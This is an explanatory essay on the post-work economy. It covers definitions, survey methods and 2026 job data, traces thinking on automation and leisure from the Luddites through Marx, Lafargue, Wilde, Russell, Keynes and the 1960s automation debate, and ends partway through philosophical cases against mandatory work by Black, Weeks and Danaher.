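# The post-work economy: arguments for a life without compulsory work, and public distrust of the companies automating it

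## What a post-work economy is and what is disputed about it

A post-work economy is one in which machines do most production and a decent income does not depend on having a job. No country has one. Philosophers and economists have long argued over whether it would be worth having. The debate now also includes whether the public has reason to believe the technology companies whose machines would bring such an economy about.

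The debate over a post-work economy is current because AI systems are taking over routine entry-level office tasks. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that US white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US, which produced the figures, estimate that white-collar employment is 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend. They attribute the gap to hires that firms never made, but caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

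### Work, jobs and income

Most people use "work" to mean a job, but philosophers use the word more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor* defines work as the deliberate attempt to produce goods that others can enjoy or consume, whether or not anyone pays for it. By this definition, a grandmother who looks after a toddler three days a week is working, even though she doesn't have a job. Leisure differs because its value stays with the person who does it, so a parent can hire someone to cook for them but not to sunbathe for them.

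Writers on post-work disagree about whether "work" includes unpaid work. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, whose *Inventing the Future* (2015) helped to popularise post-work ideas, meant only wage labour. Hester and Stronge (2020), who defend post-work writing against its critics, concede that this leaves out the care and housework that women have mostly done for little or no pay. In *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'*, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns define a post-work society as one where technology has displaced most paid and unpaid work. They still expect people to provide emotional care, and argue that justice would then require everyone to share it equally. If robots replaced every checkout worker in a country but no machine could put a child to bed, a good deal of work would have gone by Srnicek and Williams's definition, but a mother of three might find her unpaid work little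 changed. The definition of a post-work economy centres on jobs because income depends on them, but it leaves open who would do the unpaid care.

Mandatory work is paid work that people must do because they would otherwise lack the means to live. A retired teacher with a full pension who tutors two pupils a week is not doing mandatory work, even if she earns the same hourly pay as a cashier who needs his wages for rent. Bob Black's essay "The Abolition of Work" (1985) opens with the demand that no one should ever work, but Black defines work as "compulsory production", so the demand does not apply to someone who bakes bread for the neighbours because she likes baking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most anti-work literature likewise objects to employment in its present form, and seldom to productive activity as such.

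Automation means having a machine do a task that a person did. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, defines it in nearly the same way. A railway station that installs ticket machines and closes the counter has automated ticket sales. With augmentation, the machine helps the person do the task, as when a translator corrects a machine's draft instead of starting from a blank page. The line between the two is not firm, because if the machine helps a translator get through three times as many pages, the agency may need one translator where it had three. Whether the other two keep their jobs depends on how much more translation customers buy once it is cheap.

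If jobs stop supplying most people's income, they will need another source, and the best-known proposal is universal basic income (UBI). The Basic Income Earth Network's *About basic income* defines it as a regular cash payment made to everyone individually, without a means test or work requirement. The Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income?* uses a separate term, guaranteed income, for unconditional payments that go only to selected residents.

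The Marshall Islands, a small Pacific state, began paying a UBI on 26 November 2025. The first quarterly payment was $201.92, according to Johnson's *Marshall Islands abuzz over ‘UBI’*. RNZ's *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration* reports that 40,000 people have signed up for the payments, which come to about US$800 a year. One person who signed up, Iohaan Anjolok, is a paralegal in the capital who lives from one pay cheque to the next. None of the five parts of the definition concerns the amount, so a payment can be a UBI without making work any less compulsory.

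The money comes from a national trust fund that the United States financed under a treaty. The scheme is therefore also a modest example of a public wealth fund, a publicly owned pool of shares or other assets whose returns go to citizens or the state.

A job guarantee is a government promise of a paid job to anyone who wants one. Someone who loses a job at an insurance office could be given work in a school kitchen or on a home-care team. This is a remedy for unemployment, but by itself it leads away from a post-work economy because people still have to work for the income. Its defenders favour it for that reason. The philosopher Jon Elster defended it by arguing that people realise themselves through work, though a standing worry is that the jobs a government invents might not let them do so. Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on the economy, takes a weaker position on the same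 side. Irwin and Brown describe his proposal to spend revenue from AI on new jobs in caregiving, education and public services, and to put full employment ahead of cash payments.

### Optional jobs and missing jobs

Mass unemployment, a society where jobs are optional and a society without jobs can look alike, because in all three a great many adults are not working. In mass unemployment, people can get an income only through a job and cannot find one, even if the machines are as good as anyone hoped. Where jobs are optional, people have a decent income anyway, and someone who wants to be a nurse or run a café can still do it, for extra money or for its own sake. In a society without jobs, nobody pays for human labour, perhaps because machines do everything better and more cheaply, so someone who wants a job as a nurse cannot get one, however comfortable her income. A post-work economy need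 not go that far. The difference between optional jobs and no jobs may hardly matter to people who dislike their work, but for people who love theirs it is nearly the whole dispute.

The unemployment rate is a poor way to tell these apart. It was 4.0 percent in the United States in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), so AI has not produced mass unemployment. But over the same year the share of people aged 16 and over who had a job fell from 59.6 to 59.3 percent. Both can happen because the rate leaves out anyone without a job who has not looked for work in the past four weeks or could not take a job. About 5.5 million Americans wanted a job but were not counted for those reasons. Roughly 100 million more were outside the labour force and did not want a job, among them pensioners, students and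 parents at home. In a post-work economy that worked as promised, the unemployment rate could be zero with hardly anyone employed, because nobody without a job would be looking for one.

Writers also differ on how much has to change before the term applies. Cholbi (2018), in *The Desire For Work As An Adaptive Preference*, describes a future in which employment has "a dramatically reduced place in human affairs", which is a matter of degree. Hester and Stronge think the demand for a shorter working week best identifies a text as post-work, so a four-day week would already be a step toward a post-work economy. Weeks (2011), in *The Problem with Work*, uses "postwork society" to point toward "a horizon of utopian possibility" and deliberately does not specify what that society would be like. On readings like these, a country could keep becoming more post-work without ever having a fully post-work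 economy.

### Good, wanted, believed

People tend to confuse three disputes about a post-work economy: whether it would be good, whether people want it, and whether they believe those who promise it.

Whether a post-work economy would be good is mostly a matter for argument. *Envisioning the Future of Work* (Spencer, 2026) contrasts two camps. Economists such as Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson hold that work gives people meaning. They want a "work-full" future in which technology assists workers, and they dismiss UBI as "defeatist". Post-work writers such as Srnicek and Williams think that work under capitalism is mostly meaningless and want machines to take it over. The reciprocity objection, that people able to contribute should not live off the work of others, does not depend on whether work gives people meaning. It could be raised even against a life that everyone agreed was pleasant.

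Surveys can measure what people want, which may differ from what philosophers argue is good for them. People might benefit from freedom from compulsory work and still vote against it. One long-running measure is employment commitment, the wish to keep a paid job even without needing the money.

Wanting a life without compulsory work is also different from believing the companies that promise automation will make everyone rich. Suppose a warehouse picker's employer is bringing in robots. She would gladly stop lifting boxes and live on a monthly payment, and she would tell a pollster that life without compulsory work would be good. But when the head of the robot company promises on television that automation will make everyone rich, she does not believe it, because the last machines brought faster targets and no raise. If her union calls a strike against the robots, she will join. Someone who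 saw only the strike would mistakenly think she opposed a life without compulsory work.

Spencer describes a similar combination among post-work writers, who want full automation but believe that owners of capital steer technology in their own interests. These writers therefore also demand public ownership and stronger powers for workers. Acemoglu and Johnson share much of that suspicion but reject the goal of full automation, so distrust of the owners does not show whether someone wants a post-work economy.

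Trust in the makers, meaning those who build and own the automating machines, also involves separate judgments about their competence, honesty and willingness to share gains. Makers are competent if their machines work, and honest if they tell the truth about what the machines can do and how many jobs they will replace. They are willing to share gains if they would pass on some of the money, through wages, taxes or a fund, when they could keep it. The warehouse picker may think the robot company is very competent, but the better its robots work, the more she stands to lose if it keeps the proceeds. A competent company that truthfully announced it meant to keep all the proceeds would give her no reason to welcome it.

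Sharing the gains from automation has an extra difficulty, because the promise to share them comes before the gains do. Economists call it a commitment problem when a promise is not credible because the person making it will later have both the power and a reason to break it. An executive can sincerely intend to share the gains and still face shareholders ten years later who would prefer to keep them.

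### How researchers measure attitudes

The simplest method is to show people a statement and ask whether they agree. The polling firm Ipsos does this every year, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of data on AI, includes its results from 23,216 adults in 30 countries, surveyed between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Of these, 59 percent agreed that products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks", and 52 percent agreed that such products "make me nervous". The two figures add up to 111 percent, so at least 11 percent of respondents agreed with both. These views are compatible, but the overlap illustrates a weakness of asking about each option alone. Respondents don't have to choose between options, so the same person can endorse a basic income, a job guarantee and lower taxes.

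A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between options. Ipsos and Google asked people in about twenty countries to choose either advancing science and medicine or protecting industries through regulation, and the two shares in each country add up to about 100 percent. Researchers learn which option people prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it or whether they wanted both or neither.

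When a survey asks about "automation", one respondent may think of a dishwasher and another of a closed factory. A vignette, a short description of a concrete case, gives everyone the same case to judge, and researchers can change one detail of it. For example, half the sample might read that a warehouse buys robots and the savings go to shareholders, while the other half reads that the savings pay for a shorter week on full wages. Because researchers assign the versions at random, the two halves should be alike in everything else, and any gap in approval larger than chance would produce comes from that detail.

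A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. Say researchers want to know what would make people accept an automated economy, and they vary who owns the machines, how large the cash payment is, and whether the payment rests on a law or on a company's promise. A computer assembles two scenarios at random and sets them side by side; the respondent picks one, then does the same with several more pairs. To find the effect of the law, the researchers calculate how often people chose scenarios that had it, and subtract how often they chose scenarios with only a promise:

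effect of the law = share choosing scenarios with a law − share choosing scenarios with a promise

If the shares were 56 and 44 percent, the effect would be 12 percentage points. Random assembly spreads ownership and payment size evenly over both groups, so they do not distort the effect. But the 12 points are an average over every combination the computer produced, including some that no government would propose. A minority with strong views about company promises could produce the same number as a mild preference across the whole population. Respondents are also choosing between scenarios on a screen, where a wrong choice has no consequences.

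Much of the survey evidence on trust comes without random assignment, so it is hard to tell what causes a pattern. The AI Index includes an online survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG of 48,340 people in 47 countries. In India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, more than 80 percent of employees said they regularly used AI at work, and trust in AI was similarly high. Both figures were far lower in most of Europe and North America. Trust may lead people to use AI, or using it may build trust. Employers may also encourage both. In India, about 85 to 90 percent of respondents said their organisation supported AI strategy, training and governance. Some of the pattern could also come from who answered, since the Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. The country differences remained after adjustment for age and education,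 which weakens this last explanation but not the others.

The same difficulty arises if people who distrust technology companies turn out to oppose automation. Distrust might cause the opposition, dislike of automation might lead people to distrust the firms that sell it, or fear for their own jobs might cause both. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change trust itself. For instance, they could give a random half of the sample a true account of a company that broke a promise to its workers, then compare the two halves' views on automation. Even this would not fully isolate the effect of trust, because the story may also make people more afraid for their jobs.

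## Early hopes for a life of leisure and early suspicion of machine owners, 1811 to 1970

The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Many of them had worked at similar machines all their lives. They signed threatening letters "Ned Ludd", after a knitter's apprentice who, the story went, had taken a hammer to his frame when told to adjust it. "Luddite" now means someone who hates new technology. Randall (2006), in *Engines of Mischief*, traces this meaning to Victorian pride in industry and thinks it seriously misstates how the Luddites saw machinery.

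### What the Luddites objected to

The trouble began in the stocking trade around Nottingham. Merchants called hosiers gave out work to knitters in the villages and paid them by the piece. Most knitters rented their knitting frames and owed the rent even in weeks when they had no work. By 1811 piece rates were falling because the market for stockings had shrunk. Investors had also bought frames to rent out, which brought more knitters into the trade, and the growing number of women and apprentices made it harder to hold rates up. Meanwhile, two bad harvests had made food expensive.

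Knitters had long used wide frames to make pantaloons without dispute. Then some hosiers began using them for stockings. A wide frame produced a flat sheet of cloth, which a worker with little training could cut up and sew into stockings. Knitters objected to these "cut-ups" because they were shoddy and undercut the price of stockings knitted in one piece. They also believed that cut-ups broke a royal charter from Charles II, which allowed the destruction of frames that made fraudulent goods.

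Early in 1811 knitters in the village of Arnold pulled the jack-wires out of frames that made cut-ups, which stopped the frames without ruining them. The hosiers refused to give way, and on 11 March a crowd broke fifty frames. A fortnight later the hosiers condemned the violence but recommended that the trade pay the old prices for properly made stockings. The agreement lasted through the summer, but then broke down and the attacks resumed. In March 1812 the hosier George Rowbottom received a letter with a gallows drawn on it. The writer warned him to give out only work that was "full fashion full price and proper size", but did not ask him to give up a machine.

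The knitters had few lawful ways to press their case. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* explains that Parliament had repealed many laws regulating wages and apprenticeships, and had banned trade unions in 1799. Hobsbawm's *The machine breakers* (1952) called the attacks "collective bargaining by riot". Strikes were hard to organise among people who worked in scattered cottages and had no strike fund, but strikebreakers could not use a broken frame. Hobsbawm found no hostility to machines as such in the Nottingham attacks. Even where workers did fight labour-saving machines, he thought they chose their targets. Lancashire rioters in 1778–80 spared spinning machines with 24 spindles or fewer, which fitted in a cottage, and broke the larger ones that only a factory could use.

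Nottingham fits this reading most easily. Randall calls resistance to labour-saving technology the one feature that all the Luddites shared, but says the Nottingham knitters fit that description least well. In Yorkshire the Luddites attacked shearing frames, which did the work of skilled cloth finishers. In Stockport the manufacturer Thomas Garside received a letter threatening to destroy his dressing machines and steam looms, "Let Who Will be the Owners". That threat is hard to read as a complaint about one bad employer. Origins' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd* also lists shearing frames and mechanical looms among the machines the Luddites opposed, because such machines reduced skilled workers to dependence.

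Historians disagree less than the labels suggest. Hobsbawm accepted that many workers opposed new machines, and thought their fear of unemployment was justified. The shearing frame replaced the cloth finisher's whole trade, so he had reason to oppose it, whoever owned it, unless someone offered him another living. Neither historian finds a general dislike of invention. The Duke of Newcastle noted in November 1811 that the new frames let manufacturers employ women in work that men had done. Part of the custom the knitters defended was keeping others out, so their cause was not purely one of the weak against the strong.

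Parliament made frame-breaking a capital offence in 1812. Hobsbawm writes that the government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites and that no one in Nottinghamshire informed on them.

### Marx on machines and free time

Karl Marx thought the Luddites had attacked the wrong thing. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), he wrote that it took time and experience before workers learned to distinguish between machinery and "its employment by capital". This was unfair to the Luddites, because he blamed the unrest chiefly on the power loom, which was not the issue in Nottingham. The Lancashire rioters who spared the small spinning machines had also already drawn a similar distinction. But Marx's distinction has shaped nearly every later argument about automation. On this view, the same machine can shorten the working day or throw people out of work, depending on who controls it.

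Marx had worked out the reasoning ten years earlier in the notebooks now called the *Grundrisse*. Suppose a man works twelve hours a day, and in the first six he produces goods worth his wage. Marx calls those six hours necessary labour and the other six surplus labour, whose product goes to the owner. Now a new machine lets the man produce the value of his wage in three hours. He could go home after nine hours, and the owner would still have six hours of surplus. But in Marx's account the owner's profit comes from surplus labour, so the owner keeps him for all twelve hours and takes the three hours the machine saved, which raises the surplus to nine.

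Marx expected this arrangement to break down. Owners would produce more than they could sell, and it would become obvious that society no longer needed such long working hours. Workers would then have to take over their own surplus labour, after which people would measure wealth by "disposable time", the hours left over for their own development. He approvingly quoted an 1821 pamphlet whose author thought a nation truly wealthy when people worked six hours a day instead of twelve.

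In the third volume of *Capital*, Marx argues that freedom begins only where work dictated by necessity ends, and that some such work will remain under any system. The most that the "associated producers", the workers who jointly control production, can do is carry it out with the least effort and in decent conditions. He names a shorter working day as the basic prerequisite for freedom. In the *Grundrisse* notebooks, he also rejects the French utopian Charles Fourier's hope that labour could become play. The notebooks are therefore a somewhat awkward founding text for people who want full automation. *Marx against Marx* goes further, arguing that the notebooks' passage on machines focuses too narrowly on equipment and does not fit the rest of his thought.

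Marx's own evidence also complicates the claim that owners will always take the time machines save. Parliament forced factory owners to cut the working day from twelve hours to ten, and Marx reported that industry advanced faster afterwards than before. Workers gained this time even though the owners kept their factories. But Marx argued that owners then sped up the machines until the work was as exhausting as ever, and he predicted that hours would soon have to fall again.

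### Lafargue, Wilde and Russell

Marx's son-in-law Paul Lafargue put much of the blame on the workers. He wrote "The Right to Be Lazy" for a socialist weekly in 1880 and revised it in prison three years later. The English version is in *The right to be lazy, and other studies* (Lafargue, 1907). French workers had demanded a "right to work" in the revolution of 1848 and welcomed a law that limited the factory day to twelve hours. Lafargue considered this a delusion that priests, economists and moralists had taught them.

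Lafargue argued that machines should have given workers more rest. A good hand-knitter made five stitches a minute and some knitting machines made 30,000, so a machine did in one minute what took her a hundred hours. Yet workers put in twelve-hour days until the warehouses were full, then went hungry when the factories shut. Lafargue asked why people should do a year's work in six months when they could spread it over twelve at five or six hours a day. He also demanded a law forbidding anyone to work more than three hours a day.

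Lafargue thought short hours would also bring better machines, because employers do not bother to save cheap labour. He pointed to Manchester, where manufacturers adopted the self-acting spinning mule after spinners refused to work such long hours. He also cited an Alsatian manufacturer who had shortened the week and found that output rose. These examples involve cuts from about thirteen hours to eleven or ten, where less tired workers can make up the lost time. They do not show that workers could make up nine lost hours, and a three-hour day would have depended almost entirely on the new machines. Lafargue looked forward to a communist society, which implies common ownership, but he wrote far more about its feasts than about who would run its factories.

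Oscar Wilde wrote more directly about ownership in *The Soul of Man Under Socialism*, published in the *Fortnightly Review* in 1891 and as a book, *The Soul of Man*, in 1900. He imagined one man who owns a machine that does the work of five hundred. The five hundred lose their jobs and go hungry, and the owner ends up with five hundred times what he should have. If the machine were "the property of all", Wilde wrote, everyone would benefit. He wanted machines to mine the coal, clean the streets and do all other dull or filthy work, because he saw no dignity in sweeping a slushy crossing for eight hours in an east wind. He argued that the Greeks had needed slaves to give some people leisure, and that machines would take the slaves' place and give leisure to everyone.

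Wilde's plan left open who would decide what the machines made and who got it. The state would make useful things and individuals would make beautiful ones, but the state was also to give up governing and become a voluntary association. Wilde saw the danger in letting a government decide, warning that people would be worse off than under private property if governments held economic as well as political power. The only safeguard he offered was that nobody should be forced to work.

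In *In Praise of Idleness* (1932), Bertrand Russell imagines a group of men who make as many pins as the world needs by working eight hours a day. Someone then invents a way for each man to make twice as many, but pins are already so cheap that nobody will buy more. If there are a hundred men, the work needed falls from 800 hours a day to 400. Everyone could work four hours, or fifty men could work eight while the other fifty are unemployed. Russell argues that the total leisure is the same either way, but that the second arrangement makes everyone miserable.

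Russell called the usual outcome insane and blamed the belief that work is a virtue. But an owner might choose it without holding that belief, because dismissing fifty men halves the wage bill, while paying all hundred their old daily wage for four hours leaves it unchanged. An employer who shared the work would soon face a rival who had not and who could sell pins more cheaply. The four-hour day would therefore need a law or an industry-wide agreement, which Russell addressed only by mentioning a moderate amount of "sensible organization". His example also leaves out that the fifty might find other work, as critics of such arguments usually expect.

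His evidence that four hours would be enough came from the First World War. Millions of people had left ordinary production to fight or make munitions, yet unskilled workers on the Allied side lived better than before. He dismissed the objection that the Allies had done it on borrowed money, arguing that nobody can eat a loaf that does not exist yet. That is true for the world as a whole, but a single country can import loaves on credit and put off repairing its railways, so the war years overstate what Britain could have kept up.

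Russell wanted to keep some compulsory work. He thought it unjust to consume more than one produces, which is a mild form of the reciprocity objection, and he applied this to landowners as readily as to the poor. He did not say who should own the machines, but he saw that changing their owner might not be enough to bring leisure. Soviet Russia had taken its factories out of private hands and still preached the glory of hard work. Russell suspected that its rulers would keep finding new projects to use up any leisure, and he cited a scheme to warm the White Sea by damming the Kara Sea.

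### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In 1928, the economist John Maynard Keynes began giving talks on the long-run future to small societies at Winchester College and Cambridge. He published them as *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* in October 1930, as the world was sliding into depression. Unlike the socialists, he thought leisure would come with time, without a change of ownership.

Keynes argued that the average person's standard of living had hardly changed for about four thousand years, until people began to accumulate capital and invent machines, and growth compounded. He attributed part of the unemployment of 1930 to a "new disease", technological unemployment, in which people found ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it. He called this a temporary phase. He thought that within a hundred years, barring major wars or a large rise in population, living standards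 in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher and the "economic problem" of getting enough to live on might be solved.

Keynes's forecast depends on a distinction between two kinds of need. People feel absolute needs, such as food and warmth, whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs only because meeting those needs makes them feel superior to others, and such needs may have no limit. Keynes expected absolute needs to be met fairly soon, after which people would prefer to spend their energy on other things. He thought most would still want a little work to feel content, so he proposed sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

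People usually defend the fifteen-hour week with a short calculation. If output per hour grows by 2 percent a year for a century, it multiplies by

1.02^100 ≈ 7.2

Cutting a 40-hour week to 15 keeps 15/40 of the hours, so income becomes

7.2 × 15/40 ≈ 2.7

times what it was. People could drop more than three days of a five-day week and still be nearly three times richer.

Keynes did not do this calculation himself. His 2 percent was an assumed growth rate for capital, meaning buildings and equipment, and he put the growth of technical efficiency only at "more than 1 per cent". At 1 percent, output per hour rises 2.7 times in a century, just enough to cut a forty-hour week to fifteen hours with no change in income. The forty-hour starting point is also a later simplification, since a full-time worker in 1930 commonly did about 47 hours. With a cut from 47 hours to fifteen, a century of 2 percent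 growth would leave people about 2.3 times richer. If Keynes meant that people would be eight times better off and work only fifteen hours, output per hour would have had to rise about 21 times from a forty-hour start, or 3.1 percent a year.

Keynes worried more about what people would do with leisure than about whether it would come. He thought people had evolved to struggle for a living, and he expected something like a general nervous breakdown when the struggle ended. He cited as evidence the rich of his own day, most of whom, he thought, had failed to make good use of an independent income.

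Keynes proposed no change in who owned the machines. He despised the love of money and expected a richer society to treat it as a kind of illness, but he thought people would have to go on honouring it "for at least another hundred years" because savers and money-makers paid for the machines. He expected ever larger groups of people to become free of economic worry, but did not explain how the gains would reach those who did not own machines.

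### Why hours fell so much less

Keynes was right about growth. Output per person is now about seven times its 1929 level in the United States and between four and five times its 1930 level in Britain, with several years of his hundred-year forecast left. American output per hour has also risen about sevenfold, close to what growth of 2 percent a year would produce.

Working hours have fallen far less than Keynes predicted. Estimates based on work by the economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns put the average American worker at roughly 2,300 hours a year in 1929 and 1,750 in 2017. British hours also fell by about a quarter. The fifteen-hour week he predicted would come to 780 hours a year. Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* calls the prediction "far off the mark", though it defends his vision of a more equal society.

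Keynes thought of leisure in terms of the working week, but people gained much of their free time at the beginning and end of their lives. They spend more years in school, and fewer than a quarter of American men over 65 are now in the labour force, compared with more than half in 1930. Paid work also spread to more people, above all married women, so Americans do nearly as many hours of paid work per head of population as they did in 1929.

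The simplest explanation for the rest is that wants grew. An American who worked fifteen hours a week at today's output per hour would have about 44 percent of today's average income, which is roughly the American average of the mid-1970s. Few people would call that poverty, but the worker would have to give up a good deal that did not exist then, including most of modern medicine. Keynes treated absolute needs, the ones people have regardless of how their neighbours live, as a fairly fixed list, but inventions such as cancer drugs kept adding to it. Growing wants are probably the largest part of the answer, but they don't fully explain why Germans, who are about as productive per hour as Americans, worked roughly 1,350 hours in 2017, some 400 fewer, since their wants can hardly be that much smaller.

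One explanation for long working hours, which Keynes partly foresaw, is competition for status. If everyone works longer to afford a bigger house than their colleagues have, the extra hours cancel out, but anyone who cuts back falls behind. Samuel Bowles and Yongjin Park tested a version of this in 2005 with data from ten rich countries between 1963 and 1998, and found that people worked longer where incomes were more unequal. This pattern would be expected if people were trying to keep up with those who earned more. But weak unions could also have caused both the inequality and the long hours, and a comparison of ten countries cannot fully separate the two explanations.

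Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames unequal gains for the fact that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s. Since then, the well-off have taken most of the gains from higher productivity. A cashier whose hourly pay has barely risen cannot afford to work less, however productive the economy has become. This explanation fits low-paid Americans in recent decades fairly well, but it does not fit the period from the late 1940s to 1970, when American incomes rose quickly at every level and the factory week stayed at about forty hours. It also doesn't explain why highly paid professionals, who could most easily afford a fifteen-hour week, so often work longer than anyone else.

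Keynes allowed for people enjoying their work, but thought three hours a day would satisfy most of them. Enjoyment may well explain why some surgeons and professors won't retire, but it doesn't explain well why the average worker works. When Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked 909 employed women in Texas in 2004 to rate the parts of the previous day, the women rated working near the bottom, just above commuting.

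Individuals mostly don't choose their hours, though all of these explanations assume they do. A clerk who would happily work half the week for half the pay usually can't find such a job. A 1938 law made the forty-hour week the American standard by requiring employers to pay extra for longer hours, and Germans owe much of their free time to unions and to laws on paid holidays. Such laws and unions seem to best explain why hours differ between rich countries, while rising wants are a better explanation for why none of them came close to a fifteen-hour week. The record fits Lafargue's view that somebody has to demand shorter hours better than Keynes's expectation that they would follow more or less naturally from wealth.

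### The automation scare of the 1960s

Computers revived the argument in the United States. On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum. Its signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the socialist writer Michael Harrington. The three revolutions were in weapons, civil rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The signers believed cybernation would give the country "almost unlimited productive capacity" while needing less and less human labour.

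The signers argued that this would break the link between jobs and income. Most people relied on wages to buy what the economy produced, so if machines replaced the workers, goods would go unsold because people could not afford them. Unemployment was then above 5 percent, and the signers thought the official rate left out millions who had given up looking for work. They asked the government to guarantee every person and family an adequate income "as a matter of right". For the transition they wanted public works, more spending on education and higher taxes on excess profits, but they did not ask for public ownership of the machines.

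Congress set up its own inquiry that August, the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM. The commission reported in February 1966. Output per hour had grown by about 2 percent a year before the Second World War and about 3.2 percent a year since, which the commission considered a real acceleration but not a break with the past. It wrote that technology eliminates "jobs, not work". It blamed the high unemployment of the early 1960s on too little spending in the economy, which the government could cure with tax cuts or spending of its own. In its view, machines affected which workers lost their jobs, and when demand was weak, the least educated were the last to be hired for new ones.

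By 1970 the evidence strongly favoured the commission, and nothing like the collapse in the demand for labour predicted by the memorandum had happened. Unemployment fell from 5.2 percent in 1964 to 3.5 percent in 1969, and averaged 4.9 percent in 1970 even after a recession began. About nine million more Americans had jobs than in 1964, and manufacturers employed more people. The Vietnam War complicates the comparison, because it increased government spending and took young men out of the job market. But a large tax cut in 1964 had begun to reduce unemployment before the main build-up of troops, as the commission's explanation would predict.

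The signers were more accurate about who was being left behind. In 1969, the best year of the decade, about one in four black and other non-white teenagers looking for work could not find it. The commission had recommended 500,000 public service jobs for people the boom did not reach, which amounted to a limited job guarantee, and had urged Congress to consider a minimum income for poor families. Congress had enacted neither by the end of 1970. The government began testing a negative income tax, a payment that shrinks as earnings rise, in New Jersey in 1968, and pollsters started asking Americans about a guaranteed income. President Richard Nixon proposed a modest one for families with children in 1969. The House passed it in April 1970, but the Senate did not.

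## Whether people should have to work: the argument from the 1980s to today

The signers of the 1964 memorandum wanted a guaranteed income because they expected machines to use up the jobs. From the 1980s on, several writers made a more radical claim: people should not have to hold jobs even if there are plenty to go round. One can put their case against mandatory work as an argument with four premises:

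1. Most adults have to do paid work, because without it they would lack the means to live.
2. It is wrong to make people spend much of their lives on something without a good reason.
3. The possible reasons are that society needs the work, that working is good for the worker, and that fairness requires everyone to contribute.
4. None of these reasons is strong enough, or none will be once machines do most production.

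Conclusion: people should have a decent income whether or not they work.

No writer defends the whole argument in this form. *A Critique of Postwork Arguments* (Breen and Deranty, 2024) likewise treats post-work thought as a set of claims that not every post-work writer holds.

In *The Abolition of Work*, the American anarchist Bob Black (1985) mainly attacks compulsion. He calls work the source of nearly all the misery in the world, which can't be right, since people also suffer from illness and bereavement. His better point is that compulsion spoils things people would otherwise enjoy. Someone may like minding a friend's children for an afternoon and hate doing it fifty hours a week to pay the rent. Black also denies that society needs most of the work. He cites a guess by the writers Paul and Percival Goodman that 5 percent of the work then done, or two hours of a forty-hour week, would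 cover minimal food, clothing and shelter. But the guess leaves out hospitals, schools and everything else above the minimum, so it is little help in estimating how much work people would choose to keep.

Weeks argues that few people demand a reason for compulsory work because society has "depoliticized" it. People treat a job as a private matter between worker and employer, and accept wages as the normal way to share out income. Voters would want a justification if a government ordered every adult to report to a building for forty hours a week and obey a supervisor, but hardly anyone asks for one when the need to pay rent has the same effect. Weeks also criticises the labour and feminist movements for taking the need for a job for granted while they fought for better jobs and equal pay. She does not deny that somebody has to produce things. She insists only, in a passage quoted on For Work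 / Against Work's *Theme* page about her, that there are other ways to organise and distribute the activity. Her argument puts the burden of proof on those who defend mandatory work, but they may still be able to meet it.

### Danaher's case that work is structurally bad

John Danaher, an Irish legal philosopher, makes the most systematic attack on jobs as they now are. He defines work as anything people do for an economic reward or in the hope of one, so unpaid childcare doesn't count. His essay *The Case Against Work*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, argues that work is "structurally bad". He thinks the labour market in most rich countries has settled into a pattern that makes work very bad for many people, and that technology is making it worse. He chose this claim because the alternatives are easy to answer. If he said only that some jobs are bad, critics could reply that people can look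 for better ones. They could answer the claim that work is bad by its nature by pointing to people who have good jobs.

He thinks the pattern lasts because of a collective action problem, in which each worker and each firm does what is sensible for itself but the combined result is bad for most workers. For each of the four features he names, the question is whether one worker or one firm could escape it.

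Employers search bags, test staff for drugs and change shifts at short notice. The insurer Aetna paid workers a bonus if they could prove they had slept enough. Danaher takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit the idea that people are dominated, and so unfree, when someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. A waitress with a kind manager still has to keep him happy. She can resign, but unless she has savings she must then find another job where a manager has the same powers. A firm that gives up close monitoring may lose business to rivals that keep it. But some worker-owned cooperatives survive in competitive markets, so competition constrains firms less than Danaher's argument assumes.

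**Fissured and precarious work.** Fissuring means that a company contracts out tasks it used to do itself. A carmaker can save money by contracting out its cleaning, and the contractors then compete by offering short contracts with few benefits. A cleaner who refuses such a contract loses the work to someone who accepts it. A carmaker that keeps its cleaners on the payroll pays more for cleaning than its rivals do, and will face pressure from shareholders to explain the expense. The economists Deborah Goldschmidt and Johannes Schmieder studied German firms and found that outsourcing cut wages in jobs like these by 10 to 15 percent, which supports Danaher on this point.

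**Unequal rewards.** Managers and investors take a growing share of income, and Danaher thinks merit explains little of it. Workers who are easy to replace lose their jobs if they hold out for more pay, and a firm that pays far above the going rate has to raise its prices. But this is a complaint about how income is divided, which a government could deal with through taxes and minimum wages while everyone stayed in work.

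**Colonised time.** Work takes up unpaid hours. Danaher's contract is for 37.5 hours a week, but he feels guilty whenever he is away from his desk, and he sees students choose hobbies to impress employers. Colonised time is the clearest collective action problem of the four. Suppose two lecturers want the same permanent post. If both work every weekend, their chances are the same as if neither did, and both have lost their weekends. But if only one stops, she will probably lose the post.

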